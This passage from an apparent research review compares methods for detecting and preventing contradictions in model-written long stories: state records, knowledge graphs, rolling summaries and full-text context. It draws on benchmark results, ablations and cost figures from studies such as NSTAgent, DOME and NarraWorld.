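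In theory, tables have a clearer advantage when a text contains several contradictions, because a program that checks a table goes through every row. The 2026 paper joined contradictory documents in pairs, making 224 new documents with two planted sentences each. GPT-4o typically quoted two sentences, enough for one contradiction, and then stopped. It found 35% of the planted sentences and never found both in the same document.

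But the paper's simple method also keeps a model searching. It deletes the sentences the model has reported and asks again until the model finds nothing more. This raised the share of planted sentences found to 58%, and GPT-4o found both in 35% of the documents. The method took between three and four repeats on average and left nearly eight sentences per document for someone to check. A further call to remove the wrong ones cut the list to two or three sentences, but both planted sentences then remained in only 5% of the documents.

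### Every pair of sentences, with no table at all

The entailment baseline that Sclar and colleagues ran on FlawedFictions is somewhat like a state table, but it doesn't record the story's state. On the short stories, it reported an error in every altered story (recall 1.00), but also in more than nine out of ten unaltered ones (precision 0.52). It located only 2% of the planted errors.

Its F1 was still 0.68, higher than the 0.58 of o1, which located 32% of the errors and hardly ever raised a false alarm. Like the CONTRADOC result, this shows why detectors shouldn't be compared by F1 on a balanced set, where a method that flags nearly everything gets a good score.

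Sclar and colleagues reasonably take the baseline's failure as evidence that the task depends on context, but the baseline is not a fair test of state tables. It cannot detect that "he" is the prince in one sentence and the dragon in another, or that a year has passed between them. Its entailment model was also trained on general sentence pairs, not stories. A state table supplies names and dates, so a fair test would run the same entailment model on the rows of a table and count how many of the false alarms disappear.

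### Evidence from newer models

As of December 2026, no test of this kind appears to have been published on FlawedFictions or any similar set of stories, whether with a table, a timeline or a knowledge graph. There are therefore no matched figures for current models on accuracy, cost or false alarms. Later work on FlawedFictions, such as *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, also asks the model directly. ConStory-Checker, the judge that Li and colleagues built for *Lost in Stories*, extracts passages before it compares them, but its published comparison is with two novelists working in a hurry. It is unknown whether o4-mini would have done as well with a single plain instruction.

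The newest evidence comes from a related task, answering questions about a long story. In a July 2026 test by Saifullah and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 90% of the questions correctly with their graph and 18% with passages from an ordinary text search. The gap is partly a result of the test's design, because they had dropped every question that the best single passage could answer. On 576 other questions, which covered 12 public-domain books, the graph scored 63% and text search 31%. Neither test included the obvious alternative of letting the model read all the chapters so far.

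*Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (Tian, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a story graph on 5,010 questions about 151 film screenplays averaging about 27,500 words (or characters, for the Chinese ones). The graph records characters' changing states and links events into episodes and storylines. GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, answered 70% of the questions correctly with the graph and 62% with ordinary passage retrieval. Three general-purpose graph systems did worse than ordinary retrieval, at 40%, 48% and 51%, so a structured record can be worse than none if it stores the wrong things. It also needs a capable model to use it. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, ordinary retrieval scored 42% and the story graph 39%.

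Some of the gain came from letting the model search repeatedly. With Qwen3-235B, a larger open model, the system scored 61% after a single search, the same as ordinary retrieval, and 70% when the model could search up to two more times. The graph still helped with questions about the order of events. When Tian and colleagues removed the graph search tools but allowed the same number of lookups, accuracy on those questions fell from 53% to 43%. Even the complete system got nearly half of them wrong, so it is a poor basis for finding contradictions in a timeline.

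Tian and colleagues describe continuity checking for film productions as one use of their system, but their main scores are for question answering. Building the graph took about ten minutes per screenplay, and each answer took 36 seconds on average. At that rate, a continuity check with 1,000 such questions, run one after another, would take ten hours for a single screenplay.

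## Does keeping a state record while writing prevent contradictions?

FactTrack checks existing outlines for contradictions, whereas a model that consults a state record before writing each chapter may avoid making them. This record can be less complete than one used for checking, because it only has to contain the facts that the next chapter uses.

Wan and Chen tested this in September 2026 with NSTAgent, a program in which a language model writes a story chapter by chapter and keeps a structured record of it. In stories of 20,000 to 100,000 words, two models contradicted themselves less often with NSTAgent than with a rolling summary. But being able to look up earlier chapters seems to have helped at least as much as the record. An older system with a knowledge graph also did worse than a model that wrote the whole story in one go.

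*SCORE* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a state record helps detect contradictions in finished episodes, so it doesn't show whether keeping one while writing would prevent them. GPT-4 marks each important item in a story as active, lost or destroyed, and a program reports an error if, for example, a destroyed sword reappears without explanation. (The mathematical version of the rule makes loss permanent, so a ring that someone loses and finds again would also be an error.) GPT-4 scored 98 for item status with the tracker and 0 without it, but the 0 means little because that version had no item tracking. Consistency scores rose by only two to four points.

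### What the model sees when it starts a chapter

The four main ways of writing a long story differ in what the model has in view and in how the record changes.

| Method | What the model has in view | How the record changes |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | everything it has written so far | there is no separate record |
| Rolling summary | the outline and a free-text summary | the model rewrites the whole summary after each chapter |
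| Knowledge graph | the outline and a few retrieved facts | a program adds facts from each new passage |
| Typed state record | the outline, the record and any passages it looks up | the model adds, replaces or removes single entries |

A model that writes a story in one pass can see everything it has written so far, but the length of a single answer is limited. Wan and Chen allowed 32,768 tokens, which leaves little or no room for a 20,000-word story once the model's reasoning is included. The other three methods allow much longer stories, but they give the model something shorter in place of the full text.

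### How NSTAgent works

1. The model plans the story. It writes a premise of about 300 words and an outline that gives every chapter a title, a description and a target length. A 10,000-word story has about ten chapters and a 100,000-word story about 40. The outline never changes after this.
2. For each chapter, the model receives the user's request, the whole outline and the current record, but no earlier chapters.
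3. It can reread up to three earlier chapters in full and run up to five keyword searches, each of which returns at most eight short passages.
4. It submits the chapter. A program rejects the draft if its length is more than 20% off the target.
5. It can correct up to three passages, in this chapter or an earlier one, but only to fix factual or continuity errors.
6. It updates the record once, and the next chapter begins.

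The record has three parts. A character snapshot lists a character's location, goals, knowledge, possessions, feelings and relationships. Past events are those that may matter later and aren't already in the outline. Unfulfilled promises are things readers have been led to expect but haven't yet been given, such as the answer to a mystery.

Suppose Ilse, a ferry pilot, breaks her wrist in chapter 3 and pawns her brother's compass to pay for a sail. In chapter 4 she buys the compass back and learns that her brother, who she thought had drowned, is alive.

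| Part of the record | After chapter 3 | After chapter 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of Ilse | in harbour; left wrist broken; wants a sail; thinks her brother drowned | at sea; left wrist in a splint; wants to find her brother; knows he is alive; has his compass |
| Past events | Ilse pawned the compass to the harbourmaster | the same entry, plus: the harbourmaster told Ilse that her brother survived |
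| Unfulfilled promises | Ilse must buy back the compass before the first frost | Ilse must find her brother |

The second update replaces the whole snapshot, keeps the old event and deletes the promise about the compass. Replacing snapshots keeps the record short, but if the model leaves Ilse's wrist out of the second snapshot, it could have her haul ropes with both hands in chapter 5 without contradicting the record. The record also has no validity intervals, so it shows what is true now but not when an earlier fact stopped being true.

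The record still grows, because past events stay in it permanently. For one story of 110,700 words, the final record had 17 characters, 153 past events and six open promises. It was about 18,500 words long, a sixth of the story's length.

### Results from 10,000 to 100,000 words

Wan and Chen used 100 ConStory-Bench prompts for the shorter lengths and 50 for the 100,000-word stories. NSTAgent and the rolling summary used the same outlines. The table gives the number of contradictions per 10,000 words that DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged in roughly the last 10,000 words of each story.

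| Writing model | Method | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Rolling summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | NSTAgent | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Rolling summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | NSTAgent | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

At 100,000 words, NSTAgent had 39% fewer reported contradictions on DeepSeek than the summary did, and 23% fewer on Luna. The 95% interval for the difference is 2.9 to 6.4 on DeepSeek and 0.9 to 3.5 on Luna, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

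On Luna, the two methods performed about equally at 10,000 words but differed clearly at 100,000. Wan and Chen suggest that they were similar at the shorter length because a strong model can fit most of what matters in a short story into a summary. On DeepSeek, NSTAgent was already ahead at 10,000 words. Its lead was largest at 100,000 words, but the margins of error at 50,000 and 100,000 overlap, so it is less certain that the lead grew.

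NSTAgent's shortest stories on DeepSeek were about 12% longer than those written with the summary, which could have helped its score because judges tend to report fewer errors per word in longer texts. But the judge also reported fewer contradictions per story, about 7.3 compared with 9.3, so length doesn't explain the lead.

### What a summary loses and a record preserves

Three pairs of stories show how the errors arise. In one pair, a fantasy story, a magic stone sings when it meets one hero and again when it meets another. The rolling summary later described the stone as pulsing and humming, and as never having sung for the man who carries it. A later chapter, written from that summary, described the stone as singing for the first time since an event that came before both meetings. NSTAgent had stored each meeting as a separate event, so its record still included the singing.

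The second story is about a videotape that endangers anyone born after 1990, so birth dates matter. In the version written with the summary, Dr Vale's birth year was 1961 in one chapter, "approximately 1963" in the summary and 1963 near the end. The summary was over 4,000 words long by then, so it had room for a date. Each time the model rewrites the summary, it can change even the details it keeps. In NSTAgent's version, Vale gives her birth year as 1969 and her later snapshots repeat it.

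A record also preserves mistakes. In a horror story that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with NSTAgent, the first chapter has a Bishop Armitage, but a later chapter calls him Haldane. The model copied the new name into the record, and he remained Haldane for the rest of the story. The judge reported 15 contradictions in this story and six in the paired story written with a summary. Wan and Chen chose this pair because it was NSTAgent's worst result relative to the summary among Luna's stories of that length.

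NSTAgent has no step that compares a new entry with earlier chapters. Luna could have searched for the bishop's name, but it almost never searches. Both models also rarely used the correction tool, averaging at most 2.3 uses per story. Any gain from NSTAgent therefore comes almost entirely from making fewer errors rather than repairing them.

The model that keeps the record also has to be capable enough. With the same record and tools, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, made 15.6 contradictions per 10,000 words in stories of that length. Reinforcement learning that rewarded consistent chapters, good prose and accurate updates reduced this to 12.1, though this result comes from a single training run and 20 prompts. Even after training, the model did far worse than DeepSeek or Luna.

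### The record or the rereading?

Unlike a rolling summary, NSTAgent has a structured record and access to the earlier text. Wan and Chen removed each in turn, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 20,000-word stories.

| Version | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Rereads and searches per story |
|---|---|---|
| Full NSTAgent | 8.35 | 31 |
| Without the record | 9.40 | 53 |
| Without the lookup and correction tools | 9.79 | none |
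| Rolling summary | 10.92 | none |

Removing either the record or the tools made the stories significantly less consistent. Removing the tools reduced consistency slightly more, but Wan and Chen did not test those two versions against each other, and the difference of 0.39 is well within the margin of error. The version without tools also could not make corrections, but that probably mattered little, because the full version made fewer than one correction per story.

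The version without the record had no memory of the story except an outline written before the first chapter, yet it produced 1.5 fewer contradictions per 10,000 words than the rolling summary. The version with only the record produced 1.1 fewer. These reductions add up to about the full version's 2.6, so the record and the lookups seem to prevent largely different errors.

The types of error support the same conclusion. Without the record, abandoned plot elements rose from 0.53 to 0.84 per 10,000 words, as one would expect when nothing lists the unresolved plot threads. Without the tools, geographical contradictions rose from 0.41 to 0.64. Confused names roughly doubled in both cases. A model can easily get a name wrong if it can neither read it in a snapshot nor look it up.

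Wan and Chen nevertheless attribute the benefit mainly to the record, and the results for GPT-5.6 Luna give some support for this. At 20,000 words, Luna reread a chapter only about seven times per story and almost never searched, yet it still did better with NSTAgent than with the summary. The record may therefore account for most of the improvement with Luna, while DeepSeek relies more on rereading. A system can use both, but the ablation is a reason not to credit the record alone for all the gains of a system built around one.

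### DOME, a graph that did worse than no record

*Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes DOME, a system that stores the story in a knowledge graph. A model plans five acts and expands each into three detailed outlines just before writing that act. After each passage, the model turns every sentence into a subject, an action and an object, and a program adds the chapter number. Before the next passage, the program retrieves stored facts about the people and things involved, and the model scores each fact for relevance. The most relevant facts go into the prompt in place of the earlier prose.

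In their own test, 0.56% of the stored facts conflicted with others, compared with 4.52% without the graph. But the version without the graph had access to only the previous two rounds of chat, and so to little of the earlier story. Their conflict detector also checks only extracted facts, so it misses any contradiction lost in extraction.

Wan and Chen's test at 10,000 words was much less favourable. StoryWriter, also in the table, uses several cooperating agents and a compressed history. The calls and costs are for DeepSeek.

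| Method | Contradictions per 10,000 words, DeepSeek | Contradictions per 10,000 words, Luna | Model calls per story | Cost per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 9.3 | 8.0 | 2 | $0.02 |
| StoryWriter | 11.8 | 7.7 | 26 | $0.07 |
| DOME | 16.8 | 11.4 | 3,501 | $0.76 |
| Rolling summary | 9.2 | 6.7 | 40 | $0.19 |
| NSTAgent | 6.4 | 6.8 | 68 | $0.17 |

DOME was so expensive to run that Wan and Chen tested it on only 20 prompts, against 100 for the other methods. Its calls averaged fewer than 500 tokens of input, which is consistent with most of them scoring a single fact. Wang and colleagues reported only about 200 calls for a 7,000-word story. Wan and Chen's adapted version may have needed more because a newer model extracts more facts, each of which needs scoring, or because it differs from the original in some other way.

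The graph is probably not the main reason DOME did worse. On DeepSeek, more than a third of DOME's extra errors were abandoned plot elements and shifts of style, which a store of simple facts could not prevent. A model that sees facts but not the preceding prose has no style to continue. DOME's writing quality was also far lower than one-pass writing's (4.9 against 8.7 out of 10), which suggests that the whole procedure suited the newer models badly. StoryWriter, which has no graph, also did worse than one-pass writing on DeepSeek.

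DOME made fewer quantitative mistakes than one-pass writing, 1.0 against 1.6 per 10,000 words, but it confused names more than three times as often. A graph should be good at storing names, so the graph can't be ruled out as a cause of the errors either. Separating its effect from that of the rest of DOME would require a test that replaces the graph with a summary and keeps everything else the same.

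### When the model can read everything

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* provides better evidence that a graph can work. Its system, NarraWorld, derives four kinds of record from one graph: facts about the world, each character's beliefs, unresolved developments and possible continuations. If Leo leaves a key in a drawer and Mara moves it to a hollow book while he is out, a record of only the key's true location could lead the model to send Leo straight to the book. NarraWorld also stores Leo's belief that the key is still in the drawer.

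GPT-5 wrote 200 stories of about 8,800 words in five to eight instalments. In every condition it received an outline, a rolling summary and the preceding passage, and the conditions differed in what else it received.

| Added material | CED |
|---|---|
| NarraWorld | 0.185 |
| All the earlier text | 0.200 |
| Graphiti, a general-purpose graph | 0.385 |
| AriGraph, another graph | 1.125 |
| Nothing | 1.350 |

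The three graph systems' scores range from the best to near the worst, so the label "graph" is a poor predictor of how well a memory works. The large gap between the first and last rows is good evidence that an outline and a summary are not enough.

But giving the model all the earlier text worked about as well as NarraWorld. The two scores amount to roughly 33 and 35 reported errors in 200 stories. A human check of 12 stories per system was consistent with this, with scores equivalent to about one confirmed error each for NarraWorld and the full text, and three for Graphiti. For stories of this length, a structured record mainly saves space in the prompt, as NarraWorld's selections averaged about 3,200 tokens.

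Saifullah and colleagues found something similar with questions about serialized books. In a companion test, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 85% correctly after reading every chapter so far and 90% using their graph, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing the entry-type labels did not lower accuracy, so the content of the entries and whether the model receives the right ones seem to matter more than how the record classifies them. They leave testing whether the graph improves writing to future work.

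The most important comparison missing from Wan and Chen's study is with a writer that sees all the earlier chapters. This should be possible even at 100,000 words, since their judge reads whole stories of that length. Writing 40 chapters with one call each would require about 2.6 million tokens of earlier text in total, compared with the 7.5 million input tokens NSTAgent used per story. The full text might not work as well for a novel as for a short story, because models can overlook details in long inputs, but current evidence does not show that a state record would work better.

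### Short stories and human readers

*Guiding Generative Storytelling with Knowledge Graphs* (Pan, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) used human raters instead of a judge. Fifteen participants each supplied a story idea, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote two five-scene versions of each story, one with a knowledge graph and one without. The participants rated both versions without knowing which was which.

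Readers gave the graph versions 3.53 out of 5 for consistency and the other versions 3.73, a difference that is not significant. The graph versions scored slightly higher in the eight action stories (3.63 to 3.50) and lower in the seven introspective ones (3.43 to 4.00). A graph may suit stories about places and objects better than stories about feelings, but these groups are too small to show it. The stories were also only five scenes long, so there was little to keep track of, and the study is weak evidence about novels. The ratings measure how consistent readers found a story rather than how many contradictions it contained.

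### Costs and the judge

On DeepSeek, a 100,000-word story cost an average of $1.32 with NSTAgent and $1.39 with the rolling summary, based on at most five stories per method. Most of the summary method's cost is for output, because the model rewrites a long summary after every chapter. NSTAgent uses over three times as much input because it resends the record with every call, but about 60% of that input is repeated text, which the provider bills at a thirtieth of the normal price. Without this discount, NSTAgent would cost $2.28 and the summary about $1.64.

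All of Wan and Chen's consistency scores come from one LLM judge, and no human readers checked the overall result. If the judge favours models from its own family, that should not distort the comparison between NSTAgent and the summary, because the same model writes both stories. The judge also tends to file one error under several subtypes, which is a more serious concern. If each subtype counts only once per story, NSTAgent's lead on Luna at 100,000 words falls to 0.9 per 10,000 words and is no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though its lead on DeepSeek remains significant.

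DeepSeek-V4-Pro also judged the NarraWorld stories, but it used the original ConStory-Bench instructions and reported far fewer errors than it did in Wan and Chen's stories of similar length. Different models wrote the two sets of stories, but the gap suggests that Wan and Chen's error scores are so high more because of the rewritten instructions than because of the choice of judge.
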